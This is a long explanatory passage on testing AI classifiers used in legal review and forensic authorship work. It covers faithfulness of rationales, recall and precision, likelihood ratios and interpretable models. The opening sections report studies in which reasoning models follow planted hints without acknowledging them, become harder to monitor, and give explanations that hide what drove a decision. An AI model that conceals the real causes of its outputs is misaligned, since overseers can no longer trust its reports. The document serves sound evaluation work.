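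Even complete reasoning text may not contain everything that affected the model's answer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Asking for reasons may also change the label. GPT-4 rated 53% of passages as relevant when Alaofi and colleagues asked only for a relevance grade, and 31% when the prompt also asked for an explanation. GPT-4o's share rose from 32% to 38%. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the request for an explanation may not be the only cause. But an examiner who adds such a request to a system that originally gave only labels is no longer testing the system that produced the disputed label.

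### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning leaves out a cause by supplying the cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

According to Young, Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added cues to a set of difficult reasoning tasks, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the sample questions so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

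In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Chen and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long and detailed rationale is not a sign of faithfulness.

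Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them overall, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
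|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 54% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 78% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% |

The two least acknowledged hints are the most like information a legal review prompt could contain, such as an earlier coding decision or a senior lawyer's opinion.

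These rates depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and score the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 75% of cases in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Scoring the same cases with a second method raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68% to 99%.

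A keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers that followed, a gap that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also investigates. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask for reasons. A review product asks for reasons, so its rationales might mention more. But a lawyer who sees only the final rationale can't assume that it includes everything in the earlier reasoning.

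An examiner can run the same test on a disputed system, or run it in reverse by removing a possible hint from the original prompt. Suppose the invented system's instructions include a statement that the messages come from a suspected gang member's phone. If deleting that statement changes the label for "he sleeps tonight" to "harmless", the rationale about slang left out something the label depended on.

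### Changing the cited passage

To test whether a quotation caused a label, an examiner can delete the quoted passage and rerun the system with the same prompt. Suppose the system scores a long email chain 3 and quotes one sentence as support. If the chain still scores 3 in nine of ten runs without that sentence, the label apparently did not depend on it, although other parts of the chain may have provided the same evidence. If the score falls to 1 in nine of ten runs, the sentence mattered. The examiner should also rerun the unchanged document ten times, because its score may vary too.

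Another test changes a passage the model did not cite. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small open model answer questions from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

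Citations moved to the altered passage in 14%, 9% and 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained further to find correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers does not make citations more faithful, although their test could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

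If a citation changes after such a small edit, it probably depends more on matching words than on where the answer came from. A citation that stays the same may still not show where the answer came from, because the model might have answered from its training in both runs and cited the best match each time.

### Predicting what the model will do next

If a rationale gives the real reason for a decision, it should help people predict the model's decisions on similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a short profile, made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained the decision. Five other language models then predicted the model's decision on a profile that differed in one or two details, first without the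 explanation and then with it.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the accuracy of the predictions. If it rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it decided. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. A vendor that uses a separate language model to write reasons for a classifier's scores loses this advantage.

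Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 6–9% of cases for the larger commercial models and up to 15% for the smallest open ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A lawyer looking for discrimination would have found nothing wrong with the first explanation.

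This is the best evidence in favour of written rationales, but it comes from short profiles with a handful of named details, which offer far fewer possible reasons than a long email. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that language models acting as predictors can make their predictions without using the explanation. Mayne and colleagues partly guard against this by subtracting the accuracy predictors reach without the explanation. The same 2026 paper describes earlier work in which models' own reasoning helped prediction substantially more than word-importance scores put into words.

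An examiner can also ask the model whether an edit would change its answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such questions by having an AI agent look for odd behaviour, edit the prompts and count the results. One model misstated what a piece of code would do in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

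Training models on questions like these made them substantially better at predicting their own behaviour, even in situations the training had not covered. The researchers note that earlier training methods relied mostly on planted hints, and that one of them improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints but by only 2 on more general questions. They also point out that anyone with access to the model can test an edit directly instead of asking the model about it. In a dispute, the model's answer can suggest which edits to try, but only the result of an edit is evidence of what the label depended on.

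### When a written rationale is enough

Rationales are useful for checking a tool's work, whether or not they are faithful. A quotation directs a reviewer to a passage she can judge for herself, and a consideration may point to a reading she would have missed. In *Secret Weapons of AI-Assisted Legal Review*, an article on Relativity's blog, the law-firm lawyer Underwood adds that rationales help lawyers find instructions the tool has misread. Suppose lawyers ask for documents about payments to officials, and a rationale refers to a football referee. They can change "officials" to "public officials" and run the tool again. If the referee emails disappear from the results, the rationale has helped them correct the instruction.

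Keeling, another law-firm lawyer, describes a small test of rationales as a second opinion in *Results Are In*, also on the vendor's blog. An expert had rejected 151 documents that aiR for Review had classified as relevant. He reread them with the tool's rationales and quotations and changed his mind about 10. He kept his decision on the other 141, so he was not simply deferring to the tool. But Keeling does not describe a comparison group of documents reread without rationales, so rereading alone might have changed some of the 10 decisions. The expert also did not recheck documents that both he and the tool had rejected, so the test would have missed any errors they shared there.

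A rationale is enough for this kind of work because a person reads the document and decides again. If the quotation had nothing to do with the label, she loses only a little time, as long as she reads enough of the document to notice what the quotation leaves out.

That protection disappears when nobody reads the documents. Underwood suggests that teams can confidently label large groups of documents at once when the rationales are clear and consistently match the project's criteria. But a model can write a clear, consistent rationale for a wrong label, so the team also needs to measure the error rate on a sample.

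Underwood also writes that rationales and quotations "reveal exactly why" the tool coded a document as it did. None of the studies above supports a claim that strong, and the claim matters most when a party offers a rationale as proof of why a system reached its decision. If a prosecutor relied on the invented rationale for "he sleeps tonight", the defence could accept that "sleeps" sometimes means killing and still dispute that this was why the system labelled the message a threat. The defence could ask the prosecution to run the message again with "eats" in place of "sleeps", and then with the original wording but no mention of whose phone it came from.

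## Measuring reliability without an explanation

An examiner can measure how often a classifier is right without knowing why it gives the scores it does. She needs a sample of texts like those in the case, people to label them, and two figures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

TP is the number of relevant texts that the classifier flagged, FN is the number it missed, and FP is the number of irrelevant texts it flagged. Recall is the share of relevant texts that it flagged, and precision is the share of flagged texts that were relevant.

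### Setting up the test

1. Define the category in writing.
2. Fix the model version and the threshold.
3. Draw a random sample of the case material, including texts that the classifier did not flag.
4. Have people label the sample without seeing the scores.
5. Calculate recall and precision, with an interval for each.
6. Repeat the calculation for every subgroup that matters in the case.

The definition has to settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether a joke or one gang member's report of another's threat counts as a threat to life. A vendor's general test results can't replace this work. According to an article in the National Law Review, the right answer in document review depends on case-specific information such as names, dates and filings.

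The second step has to come before anyone sees the labels. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves guarantees for tests of this kind, but only for a classifier designed without using the labels. If a vendor looks at the missed threats and lowers the threshold to catch them, it needs a new sample to test the revised classifier.

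Suppose the sample contains 100 real threats and the threat classifier finds 90. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method gives a 95% interval for recall of 82% to 95%. Adding 10,000 harmless messages would not narrow this interval, because recall is calculated only from the real threats. Now suppose 90 of the threats are in Dutch and 10 are in Turkish, and the classifier finds 85 of those in Dutch and 5 of those in Turkish. Recall is 94% for Dutch and 50% for Turkish, but the interval for Turkish runs from 19% to 81%. The examiner would need many more threats in Turkish to estimate recall for that language precisely.

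### When real threats are rare

Suppose the police run the invented classifier on 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are real threats. It finds 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Only 90 of about 1,090 flags are right, so precision is roughly 8%. The vendor could truthfully say that the classifier is about 99.9% accurate across all messages, but a program that never flagged anything would be about 99.99% accurate.

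Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of relevant texts in the collection. If 10,000 of the million messages were threats, the same classifier would correctly flag 9,000 of them and wrongly flag 990 other messages, so its precision would be 90%. A vendor that measured precision on the phones of a violent gang can't promise the same figure for a random selection of phones.

For triage, 8% may be excellent, because officers read about 1,090 messages instead of a million and find 90 threats. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register compares the Dutch threat-to-life model to a search engine that finds the needle in a haystack. Computer Weekly reported a total of 25 million EncroChat messages, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 25,000 false alarms among that many. If a prosecutor offered a flag from the invented classifier as the only evidence that a message was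 a threat, the message would probably be harmless.

### Searching the texts that nobody opened

Officers who read all the flagged messages learn the classifier's precision but nothing about its recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by showing that someone who labels only flagged messages would see the same labels whether none or all of the unflagged messages were relevant. To put an upper limit on the number of relevant messages missed, an examiner has to sample the unflagged ones.

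When threats are rare, this takes a great deal of labelling. If *n* randomly chosen unflagged messages contain no threats, the upper 95% limit on the share of threats in the pile is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 3,000 messages the limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 messages in the unflagged pile. The classifier might therefore have found 90 threats and missed 1,000, for a recall of 8%. Showing that it had missed fewer than ten would take about 259,000 labels, even if it had missed none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no other method of choosing which messages to label can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor.

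The practical alternative is to test recall on threats the police already know about, as in the sample of 100. But if the police found those threats by searching for words like "sleep", the test leaves out threats that use other words, which the classifier is most likely to miss.

In document review, relevant texts are usually more common, but another kind of miss is easy to overlook. Parties often sample only the documents that the software set aside and nobody read, which is called an elusion test. It takes for granted that the human reviewers were right about everything they did read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who has advised plaintiffs on such disputes, gives a hypothetical review of five million documents:

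| | Coded responsive | Coded not responsive | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A document is "responsive" if the party has to disclose it. The elusion test counts all 250,000 documents in the first column as found and another 80,000 as missed, so it puts recall at 76%. Sampling all three groups shows that the review found 225,000 of 605,000 responsive documents, or 37%. These figures are invented, but in a real review that ACEDS cites, the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons.

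### The Redgrave comparison

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test of two ways of reviewing the same 45,004 documents, which came from the drug company Mallinckrodt's papers in a public opioid archive. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence that the company had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules, such as those on marketing drugs. Being about opioid sales was not enough.

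Robinson (2026), in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*, describes the two reviews. For the first, a Redgrave lawyer revised the instructions for Relativity's generative tool, aiR for Review, 43 times over about 18 hours, then ran it once on every document. For the second, 24 contract reviewers spent about 1,123 hours reading 34,409 documents in an order set by Relativity's older active-learning tool, which learns from reviewers' decisions as they work. Reviewers then read the other 10,595 documents, which the tool had ranked below its cut-off, but the published total leaves out those hours. According to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), the company's reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

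A Redgrave lawyer who was also one of the study's authors then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result. He judged 73 of them responsive:

| | Generative review | Managed review with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |

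The intervals for recall don't overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance. They are wide because recall was estimated from only 73 documents, although the expert read 1,000.

The older tool's elusion test gave a recall of 100% because it sampled only documents below the tool's cut-off and found none that were responsive. Most of the 26 missed documents were above the cut-off, where a contract reviewer had read them and coded them as not responsive. The tool then trained on those decisions as if they were correct.

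Keeling, who co-wrote the study, also reports elusion rates of 1% for the generative review and 3% for the managed one. Because only 7.3% of the documents in the collection are responsive, a 3% rate meant that the managed review missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

He attributes the low precision of both reviews to this low base rate, but that is only part of the explanation. The generative tool also flagged 160 of the 927 sampled documents that the expert considered not responsive, a false-positive rate of 17%. Cormack and Grossman cite tests from 2009 in which precision ranged from 67% to 88% even though a typical topic had a base rate of 0.6%.

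### The same data with the tasks matched

Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis of October 2026 objects that the 64.4% comes from a process in which contract reviewers made the final decisions, while the 87.7% comes from a tool whose labels nobody checked. The Redgrave paper had already said that the 64% was "not a property of the algorithm in isolation". Robinson concludes that the two papers give the same account of what the figure measures but draw different conclusions from it.

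The contract reviewers had rejected 26 of the 73 responsive documents, so no tool could exceed 64% recall if the reviewers had the final say. Under that rule, the older tool reached 64% and the generative tool 59.5%. When every document a tool identified counted as selected, the older tool reached 97.2% and the generative tool 88%. The generative tool's advantage in recall disappeared in both comparisons.

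The second comparison makes the older tool look better than it should, because that tool had identified about three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman accept that disclosing documents on that basis would probably cost too much. Their stronger evidence comes from S-CAL, a method they developed about ten years ago. They trained it on the contract reviewers' decisions about 2,000 documents, none of them from the expert's sample, and it roughly matched the generative tool at both of that tool's workable cut-offs. At the contract reviewers' average pace, labelling 2,000 documents would take about 65 hours, which is more than the 18 hours spent on the generative tool's instructions but far less than 1,123 hours.

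Both teams had an interest in the result. The expert who set Redgrave's standard co-wrote the study, and Cormack and Grossman were testing their own method. Outsiders can't repeat the generative review, because Redgrave has not released its instructions. The data support the claim that a generative tool can do this work about as well as a good older method and much faster than 24 people reading everything, but they don't show that it is more accurate.

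### Whose judgement counts as the truth

Recall and precision compare a classifier with a person's labels, which researchers call the ground truth. In the Redgrave sample, the expert called 73 documents responsive and the contract reviewers called 120 responsive, but they agreed on only 47. Their overlap is the number that both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose:

$$\frac{47}{73 + 120 - 47} = 0.322$$

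If the contract reviewers had set the standard instead, the expert's recall would have been 47 out of 120, or 39%. An overlap this low is not unusual. Cormack and Grossman list earlier overlaps of 0.158 to 0.350 between professional reviewers, and 0.602 to 0.806 for a single archivist who judged the same records twice. On a strict reading of its grades, the generative tool's overlap with the expert was 0.421, higher than the contract reviewers'. This may mean only that the lawyer who wrote the tool's instructions understood "responsive" much as the expert, his colleague, did.

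The same expert changed his mind about 10 of 151 documents after reading the generative tool's rationales. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron adds that the expert moved six more to "borderline" and calculates that he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. But nobody independent checked whether his changes were correct or whether the rationales had merely persuaded him.

The reviewer rechecked only documents that the tool had flagged and he had rejected, not the 73 he had accepted, so any change could only improve the tool's recall and precision. A fair check would mix documents of every kind, hide the tool's output, and have a second expert resolve disagreements.

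People may disagree even more when labeling threats, because whether a message is a threat depends on what the sender intended. An examiner should therefore have at least two people label the sample, report how often they disagreed, and calculate recall and precision separately for each person's labels. If the classifier's recall is 90% by one person's labels and 70% by the other's, the court needs both figures.

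### Likelihood ratios

When an examiner compares a disputed text with a suspect's writing, recall and precision are not enough, because the court needs to know how strongly this comparison points to the suspect. Forensic scientists express that strength as a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{the suspect wrote the text})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{someone else wrote it})}$$

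The numerator is high if the texts are similar. The denominator is also high if the similarities are common, so two texts that share only common writing habits produce a ratio close to 1.

The ratio changes the odds that the court had before it heard the evidence:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR$$

Suppose 1,001 people could have written a text and no other evidence points to any of them. The prior odds that the suspect wrote it are 1 to 1,000. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If only three people could have written the text, as with the Dutch accountant's email, the prior odds would be 1 to 2, and the same ratio would raise them to 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The examiner can supply the ratio, but the prior odds depend on the rest of the evidence, which is for the court to judge. An expert who turns a ratio of 100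 into "99% certain" has assumed even prior odds without saying so.

The same arithmetic applies to flagged messages. The invented classifier flags 90% of threats and 0.1% of harmless messages, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 900. Multiplying the prior odds of about 1 to 10,000 by 900 gives posterior odds of about 90 to 1,000, which is the same precision of 8%.

An examiner can also calculate a ratio for a particular score. Suppose that 8% of real threats and 0.02% of harmless messages score between 0.88 and 0.92. The ratio for "he sleeps tonight", with its invented score of 0.90, is then 400. In the collection of a million messages, the odds that it is a threat are about 1 to 25, so a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of about 4%.

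### Calibration and two validation studies

Turning scores into likelihood ratios that mean what they appear to mean is called calibration. The usual method takes pairs of texts whose authors are known, scores each pair, and fits a formula

$$\log LR = \alpha + \beta \times \text{score}$$

so that the results match how often the pairs really had the same author. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, show why this is necessary. They used LambdaG, a method that compares patterns of grammar and ignores most content words. Its raw scores look like logarithms of likelihood ratios, on a scale where 4 means 10,000 times more likely. Many of the scores were between 50 and 100, partly because the method counts every repetition of a habit as fresh evidence.

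The standard error measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j}\log_2(1+LR_j)\right)$$

The first sum covers the $N_s$ pairs by the same author and the second covers the $N_d$ pairs by different authors. For a same-author pair, a ratio of 100 adds 0.01 to the sum, a ratio of 1 adds 1, and a ratio of 1/100 adds 6.7, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes severely. A perfect system scores 0, one that always outputs a ratio of 1 scores 1, and one that scores above 1 is misleading.

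Barlow and colleagues tested LambdaG on 15 collections of English texts with 13,146 pairs, using about a third of the pairs for calibration and the rest for testing. In the 12 collections where they used full texts, the cost after standard calibration ranged from 0.219 for chat logs to 0.888 for academic papers, and was 0.518 for a set of company emails. A single average would have hidden how little a court could learn from the method about academic writing.

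Some tests on emails and tweets had only 40 or 60 calibration pairs, and the cost rose above 1 in several of them. Barlow and colleagues therefore propose a correction that needs no calibration pairs. It did at least as well as standard calibration in about 45% of tests, but the examiner still has to validate it for the type of text in each case.

Neural networks can produce likelihood ratios too. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) used two blog posts from each of 2,287 writers, cut to about 1,000 characters, with different writers for training, calibration and testing. The better of two transformers had a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 0.388 (lower is better), compared with 0.471 for the best method based on counting text features, in this case pairs of characters. The other transformer scored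 0.540, perhaps because its 500-token limit cut off about half of each text. The best combination of methods reached 0.325.

These results give a court a measured error for texts of known kinds, without an explanation of which features of the text the transformer used. However, there is no agreed standard for a good cost. The study also doesn't support calculating a likelihood ratio for the author of a text as short as "he sleeps tonight", because the shortest samples whose length Barlow and colleagues controlled had about 100 tokens.

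### Where a measured error rate stops

The 90% recall is measured over the whole collection. About 1,000 of the 1,090 flagged messages are false alarms, and the test doesn't show whether "he sleeps tonight" is one of them. Someone still has to read that message and the ones around it, and find out who sent it.

Validation also can't reveal a shortcut that works as well on the test data as on the training data. Suppose the training and test messages come from the same gang, whose threats are nearly always shorter than five words. A classifier that flags short messages would score well on both sets, and the examiner would discover the problem only on phones where people also send short harmless messages. Random sampling doesn't help if the whole collection has the same pattern.

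Ordinary test data also does not cover people who imitate someone else. Barlow and colleagues describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in the name of his wife, Debbie. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, and he used them even more often than she did. A method that counts each semicolon as separate evidence could mistake his messages for hers, even if it had performed well on writers who were not imitating anyone.

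Results may not even apply to the rest of the same archive. The 45,004 Redgrave documents were a non-random selection from about 1.4 million, and Cormack and Grossman warn that the rest may be different. They add that the opioid litigation was widely publicised, which may limit what the results show about less famous disputes. A new language or model version also needs its own test. McCoy, Min and Linzen compared 100 BERT runs that had nearly equal test scores but handled other kinds of sentences very differently, so the recall of version 2.1 is not evidence about version 2.2.

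Material also changes while a classifier is in use. ACEDS lists several ways this happens in document review: lawyers revise the coding instructions, reviewers leave, and a party adds documents unlike the original ones. Criminals change their slang, sometimes because they have learned that the police are reading it. If a group replaces "sleeps" with "on holiday", the classifier's scores will still look normal. The police may see only that it flags fewer messages, which could equally mean fewer threats.

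Regular random samples would show changes in precision, but finding enough missed threats to track recall would take far too much labelling. The police can instead use threats they discover in other ways, such as through an informant or an attack, and check what score the classifier gave the messages. If it had flagged nine of ten such messages in spring but four of ten in autumn, the slang may well have changed, though 20 messages are too few to be sure.

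## Choosing a model that can be explained directly

An interpretable model can be used instead of explaining an opaque one. A person can follow its calculation without a separate explanation method. The calculation is the explanation, so nobody has to check whether the two match. An interpretable model may be less accurate, and for text the loss in accuracy varies greatly from task to task.

### Adding up word weights

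Logistic regression gives every word a fixed weight. It adds the weights of the words in a text to a starting value, then converts the total, *z*, to a score with the sigmoid function. Suppose an invented model of this kind starts at −4.0 and adds 0.2 for "he", 3.1 for "sleeps" and 2.9 for "tonight":

$$z = -4.0 + 0.2 + 3.1 + 2.9 = 2.2$$

The invented message "he sleeps tonight" again scores 0.90, but counsel can now check the score on a calculator, without choosing a baseline or drawing random samples. She can also work out that "he sleeps" would score 0.33. If "fever" has a weight of −3.0, adding it to the full message would lower the score to 0.31.

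The fixed weights are also the model's main weakness. "Sleeps" adds 3.1 whether a gang member or a parent writes it. Word order makes no difference either, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor" get the same score. Developers can give word pairs, such as "sleeps tonight", their own weights. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible ordered pairs, and the list of weights soon becomes too long to read.

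Even single-word weights can mislead when words tend to occur together. Suppose "sleeps" and "tonight" always appeared together in the training messages. Training could then determine only their combined weight of 6.0. Weights of 3.1 and 2.9, 6.0 and 0, or 9.0 and −3.0 would fit the data equally well, and the last pair would make "tonight" look like evidence of innocence. Most developers add a penalty on large weights, which favours an even split, but the penalty is their choice and doesn't show which word matters. The split affects how new messages are scored. For example, "he sleeps" scores 0.33 with the first pair of weights and 0.90 with the second.

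A real model may have thousands of such overlapping weights. The logistic regression that Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues tested on legal documents used 20,000 keywords. In a long email, hundreds of words may each raise or lower the score slightly, and the ten largest weights may account for only a small part of it. An expert could recompute the score exactly and still be unable to explain briefly why the email received it.

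Developers can make a model easier to explain directly by limiting it to a few features. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) reproduces a New Mexico worksheet for scoring the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime. It has seven factors and a maximum of 13 points, with 3 points for a pending charge and 2 for being 22 or younger. A defendant can see at once if the worksheet has counted a conviction that isn't his. However, a text classifier that uses words as its features would rarely be able to sort messages or emails with only seven of them.

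### Counting habits of style

Authorship comparison suits readable models better, because examiners already count features such as pronouns and punctuation. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes LambdaG, the grammar-based method that Barlow and colleagues later tested. It works in four steps:

1. Hide the words that carry most of the meaning, so that the topic has less influence.
2. Count which sequences of the remaining tokens occur in the suspect's known writing, and use the counts to estimate how likely each token is in its context.
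3. Do the same for texts by other people.
4. Compare the two probabilities for every token in the disputed text.

Suppose a semicolon at one point in the text has a probability of 0.04 based on the suspect's counts and 0.01 based on other people's. It is then four times as likely under the suspect's habits as under theirs. The expert can list the tokens that contributed most to the result, and the other side's expert can recount them.

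The method assumes that no two people have exactly the same grammar. Nobody can check this for everyone, but a court need not accept it if tests show how well the method separates real writers. Barlow and colleagues call its performance state-of-the-art, so a method based on counting isn't necessarily weak.

### Selecting a passage before deciding

For long documents, developers can use one model to select a passage and a second to classify the document from that passage alone. Suppose the first model selects "pay the inspector on Friday" from a 40-page email chain. The second model never receives the rest of the chain, so the selected words are enough to reproduce its score. The design therefore always gets a perfect 0 on the ERASER measure of sufficiency.

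But the first model has read all 40 pages, and why it chose that sentence may be unclear. If the developers train the two models together, the first can learn to signal a verdict through the sentence it chooses. For example, it might choose a sentence with an exclamation mark whenever the chain comes from a certain sender, and the second might learn to treat exclamation marks as a sign of relevance. Training the second model separately, on passages that people selected, makes this signalling harder.

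The second model may also be a transformer, in which case how it scores the sentence remains unexplained. The design narrows the search from 40 pages to one sentence, which helps with a long email chain but not with a message that is already one sentence, such as "he sleeps tonight".

### Language models built around concepts

Madsen and colleagues tried to make a whole language model more readable. Their Steerling-8B, described in August 2026, has an extra layer just before its output that represents text as a mixture of concepts. More than 33,000 of these have names, which an automated system assigned before training. The model also forms about three times as many unnamed concepts during training, to cover what the named ones miss. Anything left over goes into a residual. The model's score for each possible output token, before conversion to a probability, is an exact sum:

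$$\text{score} = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{residual}$$

Suppose a system of this kind labels the invented message a threat, and the score for the word "threat" is the sum of 1.5 from a named concept, "euphemisms for death", 0.9 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the residual. An examiner knows in advance that removing the named concept from the sum will lower the score by 1.5.

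Madsen and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model's input or concepts, and that the model must have been trained on changes of that kind. Steerling-8B was therefore trained on texts with many masked words, so a mask token is a normal input for it. Predictions about its concept layer are exact because the layer only adds the concepts' contributions together.

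The researchers also measured how much of each output comes through the concepts rather than the residual. The concepts' share, including the unnamed concepts, was 0.876 before the model learned to follow instructions and 0.893 afterwards. In the invented example, concepts account for 2.4 of the 2.7 points, or 89%, but the only named concept accounts for 56%.

A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. When another language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words most closely tied to that concept, the average was 3.81 out of 5. The layers below the concepts are those of an ordinary transformer, so an examiner could see that "euphemisms for death" raised the score but not how the model detected a euphemism in "he sleeps tonight". Madsen and colleagues acknowledge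 this and don't claim the entire model is understandable.

On seven general tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five other models. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training, so these gaps can't be attributed to interpretability alone. The researchers also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, which allows a better comparison. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with model size. However, removing the residual, which would have made the concepts' share 100%, reduced performance so much that the researchers kept it.

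None of these tests involved threats, disclosure or authorship, and the models used for comparison were much weaker than the best models of 2026. A party that wants to use a directly explainable model in a case still has to test it on the kind of text the case involves.

### A readable score with a neural correction

Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, combined a readable method with a neural one. Their system decides whether the same person wrote two texts:

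1. A program called Gram2vec measures how often each text uses more than 600 features of grammar and style, such as passive clauses and commas.
2. The system compares the two lists of frequencies and calculates a similarity, *s*, between −1 and 1.
3. A neural network predicts the error in that similarity, called the residual.
4. The system adds the predicted residual, *r*, to *s* and compares the total with a threshold.

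In training, the correct answer *y* is 1 if both texts have the same author and −1 if they don't. The network learns to predict the correction $y - s$, where $s$ is the score from the readable features. If $s$ is close to *y*, the correction should be small.

Zeng and colleagues trained the system on 50,000 pairs from each of four sources and tested it on another 10,000. They reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results with LUAR, a neural model designed for authorship, or with its Russian version for the Pikabu comments:

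| Source | Readable features | Neural model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Pikabu comments (Russian) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The readable features alone were much less accurate than LUAR on every source. The gap was largest on Reddit, where LUAR had an advantage because its developers had trained it on Reddit comments. The combination recovered most of the lost accuracy.

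To show how much of a result comes from the readable part, Zeng and colleagues define an "interpretability confidence". When the system decides that the author is the same, the formula is

$$\frac{1+s}{1+s+|r|}$$

For a decision that the authors are different, $1-s$ replaces $1+s$. The average on Reddit was 0.65.

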